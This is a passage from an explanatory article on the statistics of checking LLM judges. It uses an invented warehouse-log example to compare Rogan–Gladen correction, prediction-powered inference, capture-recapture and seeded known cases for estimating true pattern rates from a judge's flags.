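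The warehouse judge may have different error rates on real logs. The table shows three possibilities and how many flags the judge would raise in 1,000 shifts under each.

| Real sensitivity | Real specificity | True rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 6.5% | 58 | 47 | 105 |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 10% | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 1% | 6 | 99 | 105 |

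All three produce a flagged share of 10.5%, so the owner can't use it to tell them apart, however many logs she has. The equation has three unknowns (θ, q1 and q0), and her logs supply only p. The planted test supplies q1 and q0, but only if invariance holds.

The narrow interval from 4.8% to 8.3% contains neither 10% nor 1%. Its width reflects the number of records but not the possibility that the error rates have changed. More planted data would therefore make the owner more confident but no more likely to be right. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about an experiment with 48 calibration items in each of two conditions. The interval for the corrected difference included zero. More items would have narrowed it, but the result would still have depended on the unproven assumption that the error rates carried over.

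If the judge is better than chance, the share of records it flags is at least its false alarm rate, so a flagged share of 10.5% means that the real specificity is at least about 0.895. That still leaves a wide range of possible true rates. Near the planted values, each point of specificity changes the corrected rate by about 1.1 points, while a point of sensitivity changes it by less than 0.1. So for a rare pattern, it matters much more whether the null records resemble real ones than whether the planted reactions do.

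### What the correction survives

Lee and colleagues show in a simulation that the correction remains unbiased when the base rate differs between the calibration data and the real data. They kept the true rate in the real data at 50% and varied the rate in the calibration data from 25% to 75%. The result matters for planted tests because the experimenter usually makes the pattern far more common than it is in real data.

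Their result has a condition. Given the true answer, the judge must have the same chance of each verdict in both sets:

P(verdict | true answer) in the calibration data = P(verdict | true answer) in the real data

This is error-rate invariance, and it holds if the judge's verdicts depend only on the true answer. Lee and colleagues call the method unbiased "under distribution shift" in their abstract, but in the body of the paper they assume error-rate invariance and let only the base rate change. They argue that this is reasonable because people use the same judge with the same prompt on both sets, though they add in an appendix that length, style or the type of prompt could break the assumption.

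Their test on real data couldn't have revealed such a break. They took votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two chatbots' answers, and had GPT-4.1-mini judge the same pairs. The correction removed most of the bias for all six chatbots in the test, and the 95% intervals contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the calibration items were a random tenth of the same votes, so the judge's error rates on them could differ from its error rates on the rest only by chance.

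Using the same judge and prompt isn't enough, because the error rates also depend on the mix of records. The warehouse judge caught 90% of reactions at a strength of 0.5 and 35% at 0.3, so if 45% of the real reactions have the first strength and 55% the second, its sensitivity on real logs is

0.45 × 0.90 + 0.55 × 0.35 = 0.60

The same can happen to the specificity. Suppose the judge raises a false alarm in 3% of ordinary null shifts and 13% of congested ones. If a fifth of the simulated null shifts are congested, the false alarm rate is 5%. If seven tenths of the real null shifts are congested, it is 10%, and the judge's error rates on the real data are those in the last row of the table. Mao and colleagues found that error rates differed between synthetic answers and students' answers.

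Lee and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, correcting the rate separately within groups, such as short and long responses, and then combining the results. The owner could do this for congestion, because she can check a log to see whether a shift was congested. Suppose the true rate is 1% in both kinds of shift and she corrects each kind with its own false alarm rate, still using the planted sensitivity of 0.90. She gets about 0.6% overall, which is far closer to the truth than 6.5%. She can't do the same for weak and strong reactions, because she doesn't know which shifts contain a reaction or how strong it is.

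*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) provides some evidence on how often such assumptions fail. It examines whether adjustments to judges' stated confidence carry over from one subject area to another. The only method compared that made the confidence less accurate was a correction for changes in the base rate, which assumes that nothing else has changed. Refitting the adjustment on labelled data from the new subject worked best. Stated confidence differs from sensitivity and specificity, so this counts against the assumption only indirectly.

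### One judge, two models' answers

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured how much a judge's error rates change when a different model writes the answers. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The judge read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether the reasoning led to the right answer. Fiedler checked these decisions against the answer key.

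The table shows the results in biology for one of the two judges, Gemma 4 31B.

| Answers written by | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | J | 95% interval for J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 74.6% | 43.5% | 0.18 | 0.03 to 0.34 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 97.5% | 55.3% | 0.53 | 0.42 to 0.64 |

Both rows used the same judge, prompt and questions. The gap in J (Fiedler calls it ΔJ) is 0.35, with an interval from 0.19 to 0.51, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Part of the gap may come from the task, because a model can choose the right letter after poor or incomplete reasoning, and a judge that rejects the reasoning is then counted as wrong. If Gemma 3 did this more often than Qwen, the judge would look worse on Gemma 3's answers. But a correction would go wrong in the same way whatever caused the gap.

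Gemma 3 answered 76.6% of the test questions correctly, but the judge accepted 66.7% of its answers. Fiedler corrected the judge's figure using the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers, which lowered it to 41.7% and more than tripled the error.

Fiedler derives a formula for the bias that comes from borrowed error rates. If q1, q0 and J are the borrowed values, and r1 and r0 are the judge's real sensitivity and specificity on the new data, then with plenty of records

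bias = [θ(r1 − q1) − (1 − θ)(r0 − q0)] / J

The formula accounts for both of the warehouse owner's possible errors. If the true rate is 10% and only the sensitivity has dropped, by 0.30, the bias is 0.10 × (−0.30)/0.85, or −3.5 points. If the true rate is 1% and the specificity has also dropped, by 0.05, along with the same 0.30 drop in sensitivity, the bias is +5.5 points. The corrected rate is 6.5% in both cases. Because J is in the denominator, the same mismatch causes a larger error when the judge has a low J on the planted data. With a planted J of 0.30, the error of 5.5 points would be 15.5 points.

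Comparisons between two models are more fragile still. If the same error rates are used for both, the false alarm rate cancels out and

θA − θB = (pA − pB) / J

The correction therefore enlarges the difference between the flagged shares but can't change its sign. In biology, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points better than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 11.5 points behind. Dividing by Qwen's J of 0.53 increased the gap to 21.8 points, with an interval from 11.7 to 34.1, which made the wrong conclusion look stronger. An owner who compared two warehouses using one set of error rates from planted data would run the same risk.

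A small ΔJ doesn't make the comparison safe. In mathematics, the same judge had a J of 0.64 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.67 on Qwen's, a difference that could easily be chance. The true difference between the models was only 0.3 points, yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 5.7 points, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler therefore treats J and ΔJ as warning signs and doesn't take a good value of either as proof that the correction is sound.

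Fiedler's two sets of answers came from models answering the same questions. Planted and real logs may differ more than that, because a simulator and a warehouse can differ in almost any way. The gap in biology shows that error rates can change even when the judge and prompt stay the same, but its size doesn't predict how large the gap will be for any other judge.

### Using labels from the real records

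Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, avoids the assumption by measuring the judge's net error on the real data. Someone labels a random sample of the real records. The estimate is the flagged share minus the judge's average error in that sample:

θ = p − average of (verdict − true answer)

where a flag and a true pattern each count as 1. The sample has to be random, because the average error must represent all the records.

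Suppose the owner has people label 200 of her logs. For simplicity, let the sample reflect the real rates exactly.

| | If the true rate is 10% | If the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in the sample | 21 of 200 | 21 of 200 |
| Reactions in the sample | 20 of 200 | 2 of 200 |
| Judge's average error | 0.5 points | 9.5 points |
| Prediction-powered estimate | 10% | 1% |
| Rogan–Gladen estimate from planted data | 6.5% | 6.5% |

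The method recovers the true rate in both cases without using the sensitivity or specificity, but 200 labels don't give a precise answer. If the true rate is 10%, the margin of error is about 4.3 points, slightly wider than the 4.2 points from counting the reactions in the sample and ignoring the judge. If the true rate is 1%, the margin is about 4.5 points, much wider than the labels alone would give, because the judge's many false alarms add noise.

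A refined version called PPI++ gives the judge a weight, λ:

θ = share of reactions in the sample + λ(share flagged in all other records − share flagged in the sample)

With λ = 0, the estimate ignores the judge, and with λ = 1 it is the basic method. PPI++ chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance. In the warehouse with a true rate of 10%, this reduces the margin of error to about 3.6 points. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for yes-or-no verdicts with large samples, no standard estimator that uses the same data can be more precise. It also proves that even the basic method is at least as precise as the Rogan–Gladen correction when both use the same random sample of labels.

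They tested this on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and a tenth of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with the Rogan–Gladen correction. A win rate can only lie between 0 and 1, so the Rogan–Gladen intervals were too wide to be useful.

This doesn't show that the judges helped much. A tenth of the votes is only 41 to 49 labels per comparison, and the usual formula gives an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide from those labels alone. Lee and colleagues got a similar result for their correction on Chatbot Arena. None of the seven judges they tried, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough to make the corrected rate more precise than an estimate from the same number of human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

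The wide Rogan–Gladen intervals aren't an argument against planted data either, because planted data can supply thousands of calibration items instead of 45. The owner then gets a narrow interval, but it may miss the true rate, whereas the wide interval from labels on her own logs probably contains it. Those 200 labels would take 90 hours at 27 minutes a log.

She can't avoid this problem by using the planted labels in prediction-powered inference. The judge flagged 47.5% of the 400 planted-test shifts, and 50% contained a reaction, so its average error was −2.5 points. Subtracting that from 10.5% gives 13%, which is wrong even if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on real logs, because the average error also depends on the base rate. Fiedler shows that PPI++ can use labels from a different source without bias only if λ = 1/J, which makes it equivalent to the Rogan–Gladen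 correction.

Estimates using real labels were also wrong in Fiedler's biology comparison. PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but estimated its lead at 13.7 points when the true difference was 4.8. With twice as many labels, the estimate was 13.3 points, and the interval (8.2 to 18.5) excluded the true difference.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose keeping the existing calibration but testing it on a small labelled sample from each new setting. They fit a function that predicts the true score from the judge's score, using labelled answers from one version of a chatbot. For every other version, they then check whether the average difference between true and predicted scores is zero. If it isn't, the user should recalibrate or stop reporting absolute rates for that version.

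The experiment used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The calibration passed for three other versions and failed for a fourth, deliberately unhelpful one, whose true scores averaged 0.31 below the predicted ones. Every version received the same prompts, so the failure came from the answers alone. This shows that the check can catch a large calibration failure. However, the "true" scores came from GPT-5, so the experiment tests whether a judge's scores can predict another model's scores, not people's.

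Passing the check is weak evidence if the sample is small. If the owner's corrected rate is 6.5%, the check would need roughly 90 labelled logs to have an 80% chance of detecting the error when the true rate is 1%, and about 400 when the true rate is 10%.

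## Checking the judge on real records

The owner of the invented warehouse can narrow the gap between planted and real logs by making the planted logs more realistic or by establishing the right answer for some of her real ones.

### Planting the pattern in real logs

Semi-synthetic data are real records with a known pattern inserted. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tests LLM reviewers on manuscripts with inserted errors. One edit changes a speed-up from 2.25 times to 2.5 times in one place but leaves 2.25 in the results section. The rest of the manuscript stays the same, so the reviewer has to find the error among everything else in a real paper.

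*Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025) tested whether a model could detect deliberate errors in a table of data that people had extracted from documents. The model detected one of ten wrong publication dates and one of four random passages. It detected none of the 40 entries that the researchers had moved to the wrong row or column, and cited page numbers in support of them.

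Suppose robot 7 changes route after a fifth of robot 4's 40 alarms in an ordinary real shift at the warehouse. To raise this to half, a program can add a route change in 37.5% of the other alarm windows, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5. That adds about 12 lines to a log whose traffic, sensor faults and format are all real. But the lines that follow still show robot 7 on its old route, which a judge could detect. So the program also has to replace the robot's next positions, perhaps with ones recorded after it really changed route at the same place, and check that the new path doesn't run through another robot.

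The owner still chooses the strength, delay and kind of reaction. The test measures how well the judge finds that reaction in real records, but real reactions may take other forms.

Some unedited logs may contain natural reactions, so the owner can't safely treat them all as null records. In the earlier case, 10% of the logs contain such reactions and the judge flags 10.5% of all logs. If she treats every unedited log as a null record, she will estimate the specificity at 0.895 when it is really 0.95. Her estimated false alarm rate will be 10.5%, the same as the share of logs flagged, so subtracting it to correct her rate will give zero, whatever the true rate is.

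She could use the reference detector to remove suspicious logs, but that would also remove innocent shifts that look like reactions. Those shifts probably cause many of the false alarms, so the measured specificity would be too high. She could also combine robot 4's records from one day with the other robots' records from another, as in the null records for coordination, but that would also remove most of the link through congestion. If she only wants to know whether the judge responds to the inserted pattern, she can run the judge on each log before and after the insertion and count how often the verdict changes from "no" to "yes". This doesn't require a clean background, but it doesn't measure specificity.

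### Measuring how real the records look

*SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures for comparing synthetic records of AI agents with real ones. Some compare message lengths, the tools agents call and the order of the calls. Another measure, KNN-precision, uses embeddings to find the share of synthetic texts that are about as close to a real text as real texts are to each other. Others assess whether the tool calls accomplish the task, how varied the records are, and how much agents' success rates differ between the two sets.

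The researchers tried these measures on 225 conversations about tourist attractions, which stood in for real data. They made worse and worse copies of this data, either by hiding some of the text and having a model fill it in, or by repeating one conversation.

| Synthetic version | KNN-precision of final outputs | Average difference in agents' success rates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the text hidden and refilled | 0.640 | 5.2 points |
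| 70% hidden and refilled | 0.142 | 14.7 points |
| All hidden and refilled | 0.044 | 3.3 points |
| One conversation repeated throughout | 0.992 | 18.3 points |

The repeated conversation looks the most real by this measure but differs the most in difficulty. The version with everything replaced looks the least real and differs the least, although with 225 records the gap between 3.3 and 5.2 points could easily be due to chance. A companion measure does detect the repetition, because only 0.4% of the real outputs have a close synthetic counterpart. Wang and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough.

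Edited real records can also look right but be broken. When the researchers swapped the type of attraction in some requests, the overall resemblance score was still 0.95, but the validity score fell to 0.82. In one example, the user asked for sport and the assistant replied with a question about museums and concerts.

Wang and colleagues measured difficulty for three small models that carried out the tasks, whereas a judge has to find a pattern in the finished record. The features that make a pattern hard to find may barely affect how closely a synthetic record resembles real ones overall. In the warehouse, logs with shifts planted at strengths of 0.3 and 0.5 differ by about eight route changes in several thousand lines. The logs are almost identical in length, format and mix of events, but the judge catches 35% of the shifts at 0.3 and 90% of those at 0.5. The owner can use resemblance measures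 to discover, for example, that a simulator leaves out sensor faults, but needs real logs with known answers to find out how hard real reactions are for the judge to detect.

### Labelling flagged and unflagged logs

The judge flagged 210 of the owner's 2,000 logs and passed 1,790. A random sample of 200 logs would contain only about 21 flagged ones, so she would do better to sample the two groups separately. The table shows roughly what she would find in each of the three situations that could produce those 210 flags.

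| True rate | Real sensitivity | Real specificity | Reactions in 100 flagged logs | Reactions in 200 unflagged logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 55 | 1 or 2 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.95 | 57 | 9 |
| 1% | 0.60 | 0.90 | 6 | 1 |

Checking the flagged logs quickly shows when a judge raises too many false alarms, as in the last row. It can't distinguish the first two rows, which differ only in how much the judge misses.

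Suppose she finds 57 reactions in the flagged sample and 9 in the unflagged one. She scales each count up to its group:

correct flags ≈ 210 × 57/100 ≈ 120

misses ≈ 1,790 × 9/200 ≈ 81

sensitivity ≈ 120/(120 + 81) ≈ 0.60

The other 90 flags are false alarms among about 1,800 logs without a reaction, which gives a specificity of 0.95. Without the scaling, she would estimate the judge's sensitivity at 0.86, since it flagged 57 of the 66 reactions in her samples. That estimate would be too high because she sampled flagged logs much more heavily than unflagged ones.

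The specificity matches the planted test, but the sensitivity is lower. The 95% interval for the share of unflagged logs with a reaction runs from 2.4% to 8.3%. If we treat the number of correct flags as exact, this puts the sensitivity between about 0.45 and 0.74, well below the planted value of 0.90.

This works because the judge missed many reactions. For a rare pattern, the owner may well find no misses at all. The largest miss rate *r* that is still compatible with finding none in 200 logs, at 95% confidence, is given by

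(1 − r)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so r ≈ 1.5%

In 1,790 unflagged logs, that allows up to 27 misses. If the true rate is 1%, the 2,000 logs contain only 20 reactions, so the bound is higher than the total number of reactions. Suppose the judge caught 12 of the 20 and missed 8. A sample of 200 unflagged logs would contain none of the 8 about 39% of the time. Even if the owner then checked every flag and found all 12, her data would be compatible with any sensitivity from about 0.31 to 1.

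To bring the bound down to 0.1%, she would need to read about 3,000 unflagged logs and find no misses, which would take 1,350 hours at 27 minutes a log. She can label fewer logs by sampling more of the unflagged logs that look suspicious by another measure, such as the reference detector's count. She must then weight each result to account for the log's chance of selection, and still sample some of the other unflagged logs.

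The labellers also need evidence that the judge doesn't have, such as the robots' records of why they changed route, since people can't see the rule in the log either.

### Estimating misses with a second detector

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same capture-recapture method can estimate how many cases two detectors have both missed. If the first finds N₁ real cases, the second finds N₂, and n of these are the same, the estimated total is

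N = N₁ × N₂ / n

Inspectors can use it for faulty goods, as *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes.

*Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland, 2022) compares such estimates with a count of deaths at work in Norway. The labour inspectorate had recorded 171 deaths and the mortality register 141, with 98 in both, which gives an estimate of 246. A search of four registers, including these two, also found 246 deaths. This agreement is not conclusive, because all four registers may have missed some deaths. A different pair of registers gave an estimate of 265.

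The formula assumes that the second detector is no more likely to find cases the first found than cases the first missed. This assumption fails when both detectors do better on easy cases. Suppose the owner's logs contain 200 reactions, and she adds a second detector that also does better on strong ones. She has confirmed every flag, so the counts include no false alarms.

| | Strong reactions | Weak reactions | Total |
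|---|---|---|---|
| In the logs | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| Found by the judge | 81 | 39 | 120 |
| Found by the second detector | 72 | 28 | 100 |
| Found by both | 65 | 10 | 75 |

The estimate is 120 × 100/75 = 160, which is 40 too low. Together the detectors found 145 different reactions, so the owner would think they had missed 15 when they had missed 55. She would also estimate the judge's sensitivity as 75/100 = 0.75, when it is 0.60.

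A second LLM judge could be worse, because it may make the same errors as the first. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two judges each missed 8% of 1,000 real cases with that correlation, they would both miss about 48, but capture-recapture would estimate about one.

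Choosing a judge from a different developer may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that models from the same developer make more similar errors, but Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between frontier judges from different companies (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between frontier judges and small open models was only 0.07, but the small models were right just 66% of the time.

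Even a different kind of detector can share the judge's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that LLM judges repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Some of these shared errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters rather than mistakes by the judges.

Two detectors' results alone can't show whether their misses are linked. In *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025) solve this by making the second source a random sample. Their example combines reports of returning breast cancer with a review of 200 randomly chosen patients' medical records. They estimate the total by adding the known cases to a scaled-up count of the new cases in the sample. Because patients are chosen at random, the sample can't systematically miss the same cases as the first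 source. The warehouse owner would check all the flags and label a random sample of the unflagged logs, which again means reading many logs with nothing to flag.

### Seeding known cases in live use

Even a well-tested judge's accuracy can change when its developer updates the model, someone edits the prompt, or a software update alters the log. To detect such changes, the owner can keep mixing cases with known answers into the logs that the judge reads, then remove them from the results.

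Suppose she seeds 50 planted shifts a week, and the judge normally catches 90% of them. If she investigates whenever it misses 11 or more, she will have a false alarm in about 1% of weeks. Her chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity in any one week is 92% if it falls to 70%, but only 42% if it falls to 80%. She also needs to seed null records, because an update could make the judge flag more of everything.

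The seeds have to enter the system before the software formats the log. If she reuses finished logs, they will keep the old format when the software's format changes, and the judge may still pass the test while failing on real logs. Seeds also don't show whether the robots have changed. New robot software could produce a kind of reaction that none of the seeds contain.

Airports have long tested their security staff this way. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)* (2020) cites a requirement for at least 1,000 such images, showing 250 objects from different angles. Screeners press a button when they see a suspicious item, and the system immediately shows whether it was a projection.

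Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more projections also did better in the covert tests. Those with a projection hit rate one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, for example about an 85% chance instead of 79%.

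Screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower hit rate than they had on projections. So the seeded tests helped predict which screeners would do better, but overstated how often they would find a real weapon. If the same holds for LLM judges, their rankings on planted records would carry over to real records, but their error rates would not.

Unrealistic images may explain part of the gap. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projections. By their ratings, 34% showed a visible artefact or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 8% for projections into bags and 65% for projections onto loose items in a tray. The weapon images and the backgrounds were both real, so the problem was how the system combined them. *Automated X-ray Image Analysis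 for Cargo Security* (2016) adds that projections look unrealistic unless their noise and artefacts match the rest of the image. Semi-synthetic logs can look unrealistic for the same reasons.

Buser and colleagues had no usable false alarm data, because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons such as too much liquid. About 100 projections per screener gave a reasonably reliable comparison at first, but by the last half-year it took 189, because hit rates had risen so high that the screeners differed less. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images, although the airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year.

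If the people who maintain a judge revise its prompt after every missed seed, they will gradually tune it to the seeds, even if the judge keeps no memory between logs. The US Transportation Security Administration deals with a similar problem in its covert tests. According to its page on *Covert Testing*, once officers consistently discover the testers' methods, the testers start again with harder ones.
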